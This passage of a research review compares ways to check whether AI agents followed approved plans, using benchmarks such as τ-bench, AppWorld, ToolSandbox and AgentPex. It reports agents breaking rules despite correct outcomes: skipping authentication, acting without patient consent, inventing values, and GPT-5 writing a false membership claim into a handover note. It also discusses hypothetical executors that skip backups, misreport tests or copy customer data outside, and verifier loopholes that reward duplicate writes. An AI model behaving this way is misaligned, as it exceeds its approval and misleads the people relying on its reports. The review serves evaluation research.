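where r_action is 1 if the two databases are identical and otherwise 0, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will do only whichever saves more money. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and it has told the customer two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. It may look up whatever it likes and conduct the conversation in any way.

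An exact comparison is fair only if each task has one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues write the customer's instructions to guarantee one. If an instruction didn't say how the customer wanted to pay, two equally good conversations could leave the database in different states. To check for such gaps, they ran each retail task more than 40 times with a language model and examined the tasks that it rarely or never completed. Few people would put this much work into a plan that an executor will carry out only once.

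The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), keeps the comparison of databases and adds *assertions*, which test particular facts in the final state. A task can also use checks on messages or on the presence of expected actions. In the new telecom tasks, the customer has tools too, for instance to switch a simulated phone's airplane mode on or off, and only assertions decide success. One of them tests whether the phone's service status is "connected". An agent that restored the connection and also changed another setting would pass unless an assertion covered that setting.

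Both benchmarks remain influential. *τ²-Bench* was on the 2026 programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes matching the target state as the standard way of reporting results and notes that most tasks leave the optional checks on actions and communication out of the main score. A newer benchmark in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), in which agents build an interface for the customer to fill in, also requires the final database to match exactly.

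### Testing for unwanted side changes

In AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024), agents use simulated everyday apps, such as those for payments and music, and each task has its own tests of what changed in the apps' databases. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) explains such tests with two terms from program specification. A *postcondition* specifies what the task must change, and a *frame condition* specifies what must stay the same.

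One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to the coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check the agent's answer, which tables changed, and that nobody edited or deleted existing requests. They also match each new request to an expected share by recipient. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, and the tests still passed because they don't count requests and treat two to the same coworker as one.

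Abrich made the same edit, repeating the last call, in 48 tasks built from 16 templates. In 11 templates the repeated call caused no additional write. In the other five it did, and the tests rejected the duplicate in three and accepted it in two. Adding one test per template that counted the new records was enough to reject all six duplicates in the affected tasks while passing the correct runs. The tests also detected unmet postconditions, rejecting all 168 runs in which Abrich left work out or changed a value.

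Abrich wrote these edits after reading the tests, so they don't show how often the tests go wrong. He also runs a company whose software includes tools for checking the effects of automated actions. But in AppWorld's own published runs, 29 of the 249 that created a payment request made the same call twice without prompting, though all 29 failed. Lenient tests matter more now that researchers also use them in training. Under three recent training methods that use these tasks, a run with the duplicate would earn full reward.

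Checking a frame condition also requires evidence that still exists when the check is run. WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, uses a script in the page to detect when an agent fills in a field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the script's record. When Abrich ran the check once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which he had filled in an unrequested field.

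### The whole state or a list of facts

A checker can either compare the whole state with a reference or test a list of facts about it. Comparing the whole state detects any change in the compared data, including damage nobody anticipated. But it also fails harmless runs, because timestamps differ every time and many tasks have more than one good end state. Testing a list of facts tolerates such variation but misses changes to anything not on the list. Abrich reports a study by Sun (2026) that made 110 harmful changes to correct final states in three benchmarks. The official checks missed ten, all of them side changes in ToolSandbox, which tests for milestones and forbidden events.

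A third method compares the states before and after the run and permits only listed changes. *Agent-Diff* (2026) computes which records an agent inserted, deleted or updated and compares the result with the expected changes. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ignores columns known to vary, such as timestamps, then counts every other change that the task's author did not allow as unauthorised. The author doesn't have to foresee possible damage with this method, but has to list every legitimate change. Forgetting one causes a false alarm, which is usually less serious than missed damage when an approver can review and dismiss the flagged change.

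Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to approvals. The approver accepts a set of changes A before execution, and the system records the set of changes E that the execution made. Both sets keep count of repeated items, so a duplicate payment request would show up. There are three verdicts:

- *Exact*: the record E is complete and E = A.
- *Diverged*: the record E is complete and E ≠ A.
- *Indeterminate*: the system cannot establish that E is complete.

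In the invoice example, A contains one change and E contains two because of the notification, so the verdict is "diverged". If the database allows it, the system holds the changes back until it has compared the two sets, then cancels both changes. The executor is not allowed to supply either set, because it would be vouching for itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on twelve business tasks whose approved changes they had worked out before execution. It accepted every clean run and rejected all 39 combinations of a task and a planted fault, each tried three times. They chose the faults themselves, but their test comes closer to judging an individually approved plan than the benchmarks do. The "indeterminate" verdict also improves on a choice between pass and fail, because a checker that has evidence of only part of what happened has no grounds for either.

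### State-based verdicts on the four runs

The table shows three state checks applied to the database plan. The last compares the final contents of the customer database and the backup store with those of a faultless run that used the named tools. It ignores timestamps, and I assume it compares nothing else on the company's systems.

| Run | Promised end state | End state and backup condition | Database and backup store match a reference |
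|---|---|---|---|
| 1: incomplete backup, wrong copy tested | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 2: other snapshot tool, additional test run | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 3: no backup or restore test | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 4: customer table copied outside | Pass | Pass | Pass |

All four runs pass if only the end state is checked. Adding the backup condition rejects runs 1 and 3 and still accepts run 2. No pass mark for the step-based scores could produce that result. The verdict on run 1 depends on testing B properly. A checker that only looked for a file in the backup store would find one and pass run 1, and a checker that relied on the executor's restore test would make the same mistake as the executor.

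Requiring a match with the reference is stricter but gives worse results. It fails run 2 because the other tool's snapshot is not the same file, and it passes run 4 because copying a table leaves the original unchanged. To catch run 4, the engineer could add the condition that no outside party ever holds the customers' data. That condition is easy to write with "always", but the company can't inspect an outside service to check it.

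Zhang and colleagues' system would handle run 4 by refusing to start an operation unless it can observe or block every route through which the operation could store or send something. The transfer would then either fail or appear in E as a change that nobody approved. At that point, however, the system observes a request to send data, which is an action of the executor.

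## Standards that combine steps, states and prohibitions

A checker has to examine the request that sent the customer table outside to reject run 4, and it has to judge the backup step by what it produced, whichever tool was used, to accept run 2. Several researchers have designed standards that test both steps and states and add prohibitions. These standards differ in which steps they still check directly and in how they combine partial verdicts. Most come from benchmarks, which score agents on set tasks and involve no approved plan, so applying them to the database plan takes some adaptation.

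### Milestones and forbidden events

ToolSandbox is a benchmark from Apple in which agents handle everyday requests with simulated phone tools. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, score each run by its *milestones*, which are events that must happen if the agent is to succeed. In one task the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

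1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent calls the contact search with the right arguments.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The messaging database contains a message with exactly the right number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

Milestones 1 and 4 test states, and milestones 2 and 3 test actions. The milestones form a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that mean "before" and never form a loop. Unlike a list of steps, which fixes a single order, the graph fixes the order only where it matters, so milestones 1 and 2 can come in either order.

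The software keeps a snapshot of the databases and messages at every turn. For a milestone v and a snapshot s, a similarity sim(v, s) between 0 and 1 measures how well they match. The software then looks for the assignment f of milestones to snapshots that respects the arrows and gives the highest average:

M⁺ = max over f of (1/m) × Σ sim(vᵢ, f(vᵢ)),

where m is the number of milestones. An agent that turns on cellular service, finds the contact and then gives up has met two milestones of four and scores 0.5.

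Lu and colleagues match forbidden events, or *minefields*, in the same way. The final score is M⁺ if the score for the forbidden events, M⁻, is 0, and 0 otherwise. In one task the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. Any call to the tool that subtracts one time from another would contain an invented value, so they forbid the call. GPT-4 made up a time, called the tool and scored 0.

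For the database plan, the milestones could be, in order: a complete backup exists, the executor runs a restore test on it, the new schema is live with no rows missing, the tests pass on the new schema, and the old table is gone. The forbidden event would be a request to send customers' records outside the company. If each milestone counts as either met or unmet, runs 1 and 3 both score 0.6 because they miss the first two. Run 2 scores 1 and run 4 scores 0.

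The verdict on run 1 depends on whether the standard ties the restore test to the right file. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which compares agent benchmarks, separates two requirements. The weaker is that an agent gather relevant information before a consequential call, and the stronger is that this information concern the same object and state as the call. Run 1 meets only the weaker requirement, because its restore test came before the migration but used yesterday's copy. ToolSandbox can enforce the stronger one, because a milestone can require a later call to use the output of an earlier one. The restore test would then have to open the file that the backup step returned.

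A milestone can also require that a database not change between two other milestones. Suppose the executor migrates without a backup, notices the omission, makes and tests a backup of the old table, and repeats the migration. Every milestone now has a match in the right order, so the score is 1, although the first migration had no backup. Requiring the schema to stay the same from the start of the run until the restore test would catch this. A similar check on the backup store, lasting until the tests pass, would catch an executor that deleted the backup too early. This second check is stricter than the plan, though, because it would wrongly flag a routine nightly backup that arrived during the migration.

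Averaging is a weakness of the design because a more detailed plan reduces the penalty for skipping each safeguard. Missing the restore test lowers the score by 0.2 in a graph of five milestones but by only 0.05 in a graph of twenty. The graph also doesn't cover events that its author did not list, which may be why ToolSandbox's checks missed ten side changes in Sun's study.

Writing the graphs also takes a lot of work. One expert wrote the scenarios and milestones, a second tried to complete the tasks as an agent would, and the team then ran at least four rounds of tests with models. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it requires deep knowledge of the tools and many iterations.

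In *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts the graph before the agent starts. The model writes about six candidate graphs from the instruction, the list of tools and some information about the initial state. Software discards any candidate that names an unavailable tool or contains a loop, and keeps the milestones that appear in a majority of the rest. The generated graphs contained 82% of the tool operations in ToolSandbox's expert graphs, but only 75% of the forbidden events. The preprint credits ToolSandbox to the wrong authors, so its details call for some caution. A generator that misses a quarter of the prohibitions cannot replace someone who knows the system, but it could draft a list for the engineer to correct before approving the plan.

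Shi and colleagues' system checks for forbidden events as soon as the agent attempts a tool call, but counts a milestone as met only after the tool has returned its result. The same timing would suit approved plans, because a monitor has to stop a forbidden transfer before it happens but can tell whether a backup worked only from the result.

Milestones can also be used as prescribed steps. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) uses ToolSandbox's milestones to score single steps. When a user asks for the local temperature, the expected step is a call to the weather tool, and reading the user's messages instead counts as a miss even if that would have been plausible. This scoring leaves much less room for other routes through the milestone graph.

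### Gates and averages

A designer who combines several checks must decide whether passing one can make up for failing another. Averaging the scores allows this, but under a *gate*, the AI fails overall if it fails any one check.

Procedure-Aware Evaluation (PAE), the method in *Beyond Task Completion*, is a gate. It multiplies task success by six pass-or-fail checks:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

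U is 1 if the agent completed the task by the benchmark's own criterion and otherwise 0. Each I is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

- I_pc, policy compliance: the agent's actions obeyed the rules.
- I_pf, policy faithfulness: what the agent told the user about the rules was correct.
- I_ec, execution consistency: the agent did what it claimed to have done.
- I_df, data faithfulness: the data it reported came from its tools.
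- I_intent, intent adherence: it respected the user's stated preferences.
- I_qf, question fulfilment: it answered the user's direct questions or explained why it did not.

Several of these checks concern what the agent said, which neither a list of steps nor a list of promised states covers. If the executor in run 1 told the engineer that it had tested the new backup, the run fails execution consistency, even though its log lists the right steps. Run 4 fails policy compliance only if a written rule forbids the copy, because PAE's policy checks need an explicit policy and do not cover unwritten expert norms.

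AgentPex, a tool from researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, is more forgiving. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, use a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and to predict a plan for the task. Separate evaluators then score the trace against the plan and each set of rules, from 0 to 100. If Sᵢ is the score from evaluator i, wᵢ its weight and C the set of critical evaluators, the final score is

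S = min( lowest S_c for c in C, Σ wᵢSᵢ / Σ wᵢ ).

The overall score is a weighted average of the evaluators' scores, capped at the lowest score from a critical evaluator. The evaluators for the predicted plan and for the agent's output (its messages and their format) are always critical and have a weight of 3. The evaluators for step order and tool arguments are classed as important and have a weight of 2. The final-state evaluator has a weight of 1 but becomes critical when it detects a failed outcome.

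The table uses invented scores from these five evaluators, whose weights add up to 11, to compare the rules. In each row, one score is low and the others are 100. In the last column, any score below 100 counts as a failed check.

| The low score | Weighted average | Capped average | Product of pass-or-fail checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: 20 | 78 | 20 | 0 |
| Order of steps: 20 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Output: 85 | 96 | 85 | 0 |

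In the first row, the capped score reflects a serious departure from the plan that the weighted average obscures. The cap has no effect in the second row because the order of steps is not critical, so an executor that migrated before backing up could still get 85 unless the plan evaluator detected the error. In the third row, slightly faulty wording also lowers the capped score to 85, and it reduces the product to zero. PAE leaves tone out of its gate because every model tested had a perfect score for it. But *Beyond Task Completion* acknowledges that the gate treats all violations as equally disqualifying, and suggests weighting them by operational risk.

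An example from Sharma and colleagues shows how much the final score depends on what counts as critical. An airline customer with seven reservations asked an agent to cancel duplicates, and the agent cancelled the right two. AgentPex gave the output 85 because of four subjective or overly polite remarks. It also detected that the agent had skipped a step in the predicted plan, which was to look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. The final score was the lowest critical score, 85, so the missing confirmation cannot have lowered the plan evaluator's score by more than 15 points, although many approvers would mind it more than the remarks.

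A gate also accumulates the errors of its checks. If each of six checks wrongly fails 5% of clean runs, and the errors are independent, a clean run passes all six with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so about a quarter of clean runs would fail. With an average, one mistake can lower several of the scores. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an instruction not to write to the user and call a tool in the same message, which their system may extract both as a rule about order and as a rule about output. Counting the mistake twice lowers the average further, but doesn't change a product, because the first failure already makes it 0.

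### Required results and permitted evidence

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by how well they call tools, began with single requests to tools that keep no state. Its later multi-turn tests use two checks. One compares the state of the simulated systems with a reference. The other looks for the results of a minimal set of required calls and allows extra calls. The second check is useful because reading data doesn't change the state, so comparing states cannot distinguish an agent that looked up a price from one that guessed it.

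A restore test on a spare machine also doesn't change the customer database, so the engineer could require the test's result. A required result is harder to fake than a required call. If the result must include the date and row count of the restored copy, yesterday's file won't match. But someone has to write down the required results, and neither check would detect the copy in run 4.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) judges separately whether the agent completed the authorised task, with correct arguments and the correct resulting state, and whether it proposed or executed a forbidden side effect. If the copy counts as forbidden, the answer for run 4 is yes to both questions, which gives the engineer more information than a score of 0 would. Counting proposals makes sense in a safety test but would be unfair when judging an approved plan, because an executor that proposes an unplanned action and waits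 for an answer has respected the approval.

Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, scores agents that answer questions about a company's records. A *contract* specifies what the agent must check, which records are out of bounds and what period they may come from, but it doesn't prescribe a route. Software drafts the contract from a recorded run and a person corrects it. From then on, the same contract and the same trace always produce the same score:

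S = (w_a × A + w_t × T) × (1 − v)²

A is the score for the answer, T is the score for how the agent gathered its evidence, and v is the rate of access and timing violations. The weights w_a and w_t sum to 1 and depend on the question type. At a violation rate of 50%, the last factor reduces the score to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

In one test, an agent said that a real page did not exist, without ever trying to fetch it. Two language models, given only the question and the answer, scored the answer 0.9 and 0.85. Flynt's method gave the answer 0 and an overall score of 0.191. Because the language models didn't have the trace, the comparison is stronger evidence that access to the trace helps than that fixed rules work better.

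A violation rate works for an agent that strays repeatedly, but not for one that commits a single serious violation. If the copy in run 4 counts as one violation in six actions, the last factor is (5/6)², or 0.69, which lowers the score by 31%. If the executor had taken 100 actions, the same copy would have lowered it by only 2%. In Flynt's own example of repeated violations, an agent fetched off-limits meeting transcripts and committed seven violations in all, but its reported score of 0.230 is just its evidence score of 0.384 times the weight of 0.6, with no reduction for the violations.

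Flynt acknowledges that a contract drafted from a recorded run may cover only what that run exercised. A contract drafted from run 3, for example, would not mention a backup. When there is an approved plan, the contract should be drafted from the plan instead.

### Constraints on actions

Bonassi and colleagues' extension of PDDL3 can express a prohibition directly, for example that the action "send the customer table outside" never occurs. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, point out that the extension's constraints cover only actions. Their system, which generates possible futures for organisations to prepare for, lets a single constraint refer to both actions and states.

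They also explain why preconditions can't do this. A planner tests a precondition only in the state where its action occurs. In their example, an oil embargo makes sense only while the cartel that imposed it is united. The cartel is united when it imposes the embargo and also just before it splits, so both actions meet their preconditions. But the embargo then continues under a divided cartel. One constraint on the whole sequence rules this out. Without it, the modeller would have to add a precondition to every action that could divide the cartel.

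The backup condition raises the same difficulty, and in PDDL3 the engineer needed an additional fact to express it. Polyscene's operators include "next" and "since", and with them the migration itself can mark the period. If B again stands for the backup, and P means that the tests have passed on the new schema, the condition is:

always ( (next migrate) or ((not P) since migrate) → B )

If an action counts as true in the state it produces, the first part requires the backup to exist in the state just before the migration, and the second requires it to exist in every state from then until the tests pass.

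Constraints of this kind are exact, but they apply only to actions named in the model. An executor with a command line can send a table in dozens of ways, and someone has to recognise each one as "send the customer table outside".

### Substitutes that serve the same purpose

Another proposal keeps the list of steps but lets the executor replace a step with one that serves the same purpose. Hawe, Shiell and Riley argued for a version of it in the *BMJ* in 2004. They were discussing how to tell whether each site in a trial of a complex health intervention, which has several interacting parts, had delivered it faithfully. *Accounting for complexity*, on the design of a reproductive-health programme, quotes the argument that researchers should standardise "the key functions that they are meant to have" instead of the components. For example, if a leaflet is meant to inform patients about an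 illness, a clinic where many patients can't read would follow the programme more faithfully by explaining the illness in person.

Experience in trials gives this view some support. *A realist process evaluation within the Facilitating Implementation of Research Evidence (FIRE)* describes a trial whose manual left little room to adapt support to individual facilitators. When some of them reached a crisis, the trial's support could not be adjusted to help them, and their confidence fell. *Challenges to evaluating complex interventions* quotes a similar warning that in acupuncture research, a practitioner who must follow a standard treatment can't modify it even when it is obviously inadequate.

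But variation between sites also makes results hard to compare, and some accounts of fidelity still include adherence. *Qualitative research to inform hypothesis testing for fidelity-based sub-group analysis* describes a 2007 framework with seven elements, the first of which is adherence to the intervention.

For an approved plan, the rule might be that a substitute conforms if it achieves what the approver wanted from the original step, for as long as they wanted it, without worse side effects. The snapshot in run 2 qualifies. Run 3 fails because nothing replaced the backup or the restore test. If the rule applies only to substitutes, run 1 passes because the executor used the named backup tool, so the rule must also require prescribed steps to serve their purpose. Run 4 passes either way because the copy wasn't a substitute for any step.

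This standard is difficult to apply because a step has purposes at several levels. The engineer wanted a backup so that the data could be restored, and wanted the data to be restorable so that a failed migration would not lose any records. An executor that was certain the migration could not fail might argue that skipping the backup served the second purpose just as well, and run 3 would then conform. Researchers running a health trial can start from a theory of what each component is for, but a five-line migration plan has no such theory unless the engineer writes the purpose beside each step before approving it. Someone other than the executor should also judge the substitution, since the executor has already decided in its own favour.

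### A combined rule for the database plan

Three tests are enough to classify all four runs correctly. To conform, a run must reach the promised end state, meet the backup condition and never send customer data outside the company. Run 2 passes all three tests, runs 1 and 3 fail the backup condition, and run 4 breaks the ban on sending customer data out.

This success is limited evidence for the combined rule, because the ban was written with run 4 in mind. If, instead of copying the table to an outside service, the executor had copied it to a folder that every employee can read, created a new administrator account or switched off an alarm, the engineer would have objected, but the rule would have passed the run. Adding a ban for each of these actions would still miss other objectionable actions that nobody had listed.

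A broader ban creates false alarms. Many companies keep their backups with a cloud provider, which is an outside party, so a ban on sending customer data outside the company would forbid the plan's first step. The engineer could exempt that provider, but then the ban might not cover a copy sent to somebody else's account with the same provider.

### Fresh approval for unlisted actions

The engineer could instead reverse the default, so that the executor may read freely but needs fresh approval for any action that writes or sends something and is not in the plan. This rule would cover the copy in run 4 without anyone having to foresee it. *Beyond Task Completion* uses a similar division, sorting an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating. Zhang and colleagues apply the same default to changes in a database, whereas this rule applies it to actions before they happen.

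The table compares this rule with the others. "Asks" means that a monitor would stop the executor and ask the engineer. If the executor went ahead without asking, the verdict is a fail.

| Rule | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct verdict, by the engineer's objections* | *Fail* | *Pass* | *Fail* | *Fail* |
| Exact match with the steps | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| In-order match with the steps | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
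| End state | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| End state and backup condition | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Each step, or a substitute, serves its purpose | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| End state, backup condition and ban on sending data outside | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Fresh approval for unlisted writing and sending | Pass | Asks | Pass | Asks |
| End state, backup condition and fresh approval | Fail | Asks | Fail | Asks |

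By itself, the fresh-approval rule passes runs 1 and 3, because an omitted or botched step involves no unlisted action. The rule can therefore only supplement the tests on states. It also treats run 2 the same as run 4. The executor has to ask for approval to use the other snapshot tool, because that tool writes a file, and has to ask again for the additional test run if the tests create temporary tables, as tests often do.

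An ordinary migration contains many more such actions. The executor may create a temporary folder, lock a table, add a line to a migration history, or tell the engineer that step 3 has finished. Suppose each migration involves ten harmless actions and one migration in fifty also includes a harmful one. The engineer would then see 500 harmless requests for every harmful one.

Sharma and colleagues predict that developers will suffer from alert fatigue if a tool flags minor deviations alongside serious ones, but they did not measure this. If engineers did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, they would themselves approve the copy in about six cases out of seven.

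Letting the executor read freely is not entirely safe. A web search that contains a customer's name discloses the name to the search company, although it looks like reading. The rule has to classify actions by their effects, which may not be clear from a tool's name.

The engineer can reduce the number of requests by approving some classes of action in advance, such as writing to a temporary folder, sending messages to the engineer or using any of three snapshot tools. The engineer has to think of these exemptions ahead of time, just as with bans, but the only consequence of forgetting one is an extra request to answer.

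Forgetting to ban an action does the most harm when the action can't be undone. So the engineer might require fresh approval only for unlisted actions that send data out or destroy it, and check the promised states to detect harm from other writes. The AI would still have to ask for approval in run 4, but not in run 2, as long as the snapshot stays inside the company. It could also create the new administrator account without approval, since doing so neither sends nor destroys data.

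## How often a correct end state hides a departure that matters

Runs 1, 3 and 4 of the database plan all reach the promised end state, but the engineer has reason to object to each. Because these runs are invented, they can show that checking the end state misses serious departures, but not how often. Several research groups have measured something close to this by counting how often an AI agent broke a rule in runs where it reached the correct result. Their rates range from under 1% to 83%, largely because they define rule-breaking differently.

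None of these groups tested approved plans. Their rules come from company policies, regulations or the limits of a test, and an executor can break such a rule without departing from a plan, or the reverse. For example, an executor that skips the backup departs from the engineer's plan even if no company policy requires backups. The results are still the nearest available evidence, because they show how often a correct outcome hides conduct that somebody had ruled out in advance.

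### Rule-breaking in successful customer-service runs

*Beyond Task Completion* applies its six-check gate to the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that compares the final database with a reference. Three models attempted each task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then judged the runs using the company's policy, the correct solution and the full transcript.

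Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes failed at least one of the six checks, depending on the model and the domain. The table shows the share of all runs that counted as successes before and after applying the checks.

| Model | Retail: benchmark score | Retail: after the six checks | Airline: benchmark score | Airline: after the six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
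| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on the benchmark but lower once the checks are applied. A shop that compared the two by their end states would have chosen the model that broke rules more often. The checks lower consistency even more. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% when each attempt also had to pass the checks. With the checks, neither of the other models got above 6% in either domain.

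To check the judge's verdicts, the researchers read all 131 airline successes it had flagged. They confirmed 124 (95%), with similar rates for each model, so the judge rarely flagged a clean run. But they did not review the runs the judge had passed, so the true rate of rule-breaking could be higher. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents, and the review could not have shown whether it was lenient towards its own runs.

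Several of the six checks concern what the agent told the customer, so these figures are not rates of skipped steps. Policy compliance is the most relevant check here, and it covers forbidden actions and decisions as well as required checks that the agent left out. Each model made 200 attempts across the airline domain's 50 tasks, and the published rates and error counts are enough to estimate how many successful attempts failed the policy compliance check.

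| Model | Successful airline runs (approximate) | Failed any of the six checks | Failed policy compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 120 | 32 (27%) | 13 (11%) |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 96 | 36 (38%) | 14 (15%) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 81 | 63 (78%) | 23 (28%) |

Counting only policy compliance cuts every rate by more than half. Even the lower figures include some offers the agents never carried out, such as Kimi's offer to change a flight's destination, although the policy allows only a new date or time.

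Misstatements can still matter a great deal. In one run, a customer with an ordinary membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed the ordinary membership, but then passed her to a human colleague with a note that called her a Gold member. The run got full marks because the database was correctly left unchanged. A colleague who trusted the note might have paid her compensation that she wasn't due. An engineer who relies on an executor's report of a migration could be misled in the same way.

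Some of the successes were accidental. When the agent should refuse every request, the correct final database is the same as the initial one, so comparing databases passes any agent that changes nothing, whatever the reason. Mistral offered to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow it to cancel, and the customer accepted, but the conversation ended before Mistral acted. The benchmark scored this as a correct refusal.

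### Which violations matter

Sharma and colleagues found an even higher rate with AgentPex, their trace-checking tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score in 58 of its runs on τ²-bench, and 48 of those (83%) broke at least one rule.

By far the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. It accounted for 449 of the 723 violations that the checking tool found in Claude's traces, and it seems to have occurred in 128 of the 140 traces. If so, at least 46 of the 48 successful runs that broke a rule must have included it, because only 82 of the 140 traces had an imperfect outcome. The 83% may therefore consist almost entirely of runs with this message-format fault. Some of them may also have had worse faults, but the 83% figure doesn't show how many.

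OpenAI's o4-mini never made that mistake, but it was the only one of the three models to skip a required authentication. It did so seven times, changing customers' accounts without first verifying who was asking. Yet it also got the best score for following rules about the order and combination of steps, with 80.6 out of 100 against 59.2 for Claude and 63.7 for GPT-4.1. A company choosing by that score would have picked the model that let unverified callers change accounts. Sharma and colleagues advise against using o4-mini where authentication is critical. They do not report how many of the seven runs had a perfect outcome, so the figure doesn't show how often a check of the end state would miss a skipped authentication.

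An approver would clearly have good reason to object to skipped authentication, but normally not to a message combined with a tool call. Other cases are less clear. On 11 occasions Claude did a sum in its reply when its instructions required it to use the calculator tool. A correct sum harms nobody, but a customer cannot tell that the agent skipped the tool, and one of these sums will eventually be wrong. Sharma and colleagues ask how designers should separate commands that an agent must obey from advisory instructions. The engineer who approves a plan could settle this in advance by marking the restore test as required and the choice of snapshot tool as a preference.

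A narrower set of rules gives a much lower rate. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) checks agents' runs against policy clauses that a program can verify. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, only 10 of 189 successful runs (5%) broke such a clause. In a set of runs with a policy gate switched on, the figure was 1 in 152. The paper's explanation is that a forbidden change to the database often makes the final database differ from the reference, so the run fails anyway. A check on the end state can therefore enforce many prohibitions without testing for them directly, as long as breaking them changes the data being compared.

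Other runs had higher rates. In another set of airline runs, by gemma-4-26B, 17 of 98 successes broke a clause. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that may be attacked through the data they read, 71 of 570 successes did. In 26 of those 71 runs, the forbidden call made the change the user had requested, so an agent that obeyed the policy could not have completed the task as asked.

### Results for newer models

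GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are old by late-2026 standards, and newer models might break fewer rules. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on helping patients get care that a clinician has recommended. It uses 47 simulated cases built from real ones. In each case, the agent must deal with parties such as insurers, clinics and suppliers, find out which can help, and get the patient's permission before acting.

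The software grades these runs without using a language model. At every action, it checks whether the agent has the necessary permission and has confirmed the facts it relies on, and whether the case prohibits the action. In 921 of 1,974 runs the agent reached all the required outcomes, but in 254 of those (28%) it broke at least one rule. In 164 runs the agent lacked a permission, in 126 it acted or wrote without the necessary evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited. Some runs fall into more than one group.

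These violations are more serious than a badly formed message. Most of the missing permissions concerned the patient's consent, and an agent cannot take back medical records it has sent to the wrong party. The 28% may also be an underestimate, since Vasudevan and colleagues left 134 other rules out of the grade because checking them takes judgement.

Better results did not mean fewer violations. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each did so without breaking a rule in 52.5% of its runs. Claude broke a rule in about 36% of its successful runs, compared with about 20% for Grok. The uncertainty is wide because there were only 47 cases, and Vasudevan and colleagues decline to rank the top models.

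The outcome-state standard can also check intermediate states, so much of this counts only against checking the end state alone. Requiring that the necessary permission exist at every protected action would catch the 164 runs with a missing permission, nearly two thirds of those that the end state concealed.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a far higher rate in *CXBench*. They ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare. The agents achieved the correct business result in 69% of 840 runs, but only 14% of all runs also passed the process checks. This means 80% of the runs with a correct result failed a process check.

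Their leading example is a customer who reports an unauthorised transaction to a bank. Under a US regulation, if the bank requires written confirmation, it must tell the customer and give the address for sending it. Two agents can file identical disputes when only one gives this notice. The bank's records are then the same, but a customer who wasn't told of the requirement may fail to meet it.

An omission like this plainly matters, but the 80% includes every run with a violation, whatever its severity. Yu and colleagues use a language model to judge requirements about wording, and they warn that a failed check is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Like the 83% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 80% measures how often an agent falls short of a long list of requirements, and the proportion of those failures that are serious is unknown.

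### Differences that do no harm

Checks on the end state also make the opposite mistake. *Beyond Task Completion* describes a customer with a family emergency who asked GPT-5 to cancel a basic economy ticket, then to change its date, and then to add insurance. The policy allowed none of this, and the agent refused each request. It then offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy allowed, and she accepted.

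The run passed because the simulated conversation ended before the agent could make the booking, which left the database unchanged. If the agent had made the booking the customer had just agreed to, it would have failed the database comparison, because the task's author expected no change. It would still have satisfied the task's written assertions, which required only that the agent not cancel or change the old reservation. The researchers found few such cases, but they can turn into false alarms, and an agent trained on these scores would learn to stop after refusing.

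*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems, including several from 2026, on 555 tasks in which an agent updates business records. Each task has its own requirements, which can cover the calls the agent must make, their arguments and order, its reply to the user, the final state and things it must not do. For every system, the most common failure was an "action mismatch", in which the agent's successful calls did not match the required ones. Each system had between 54 and 157 of these.

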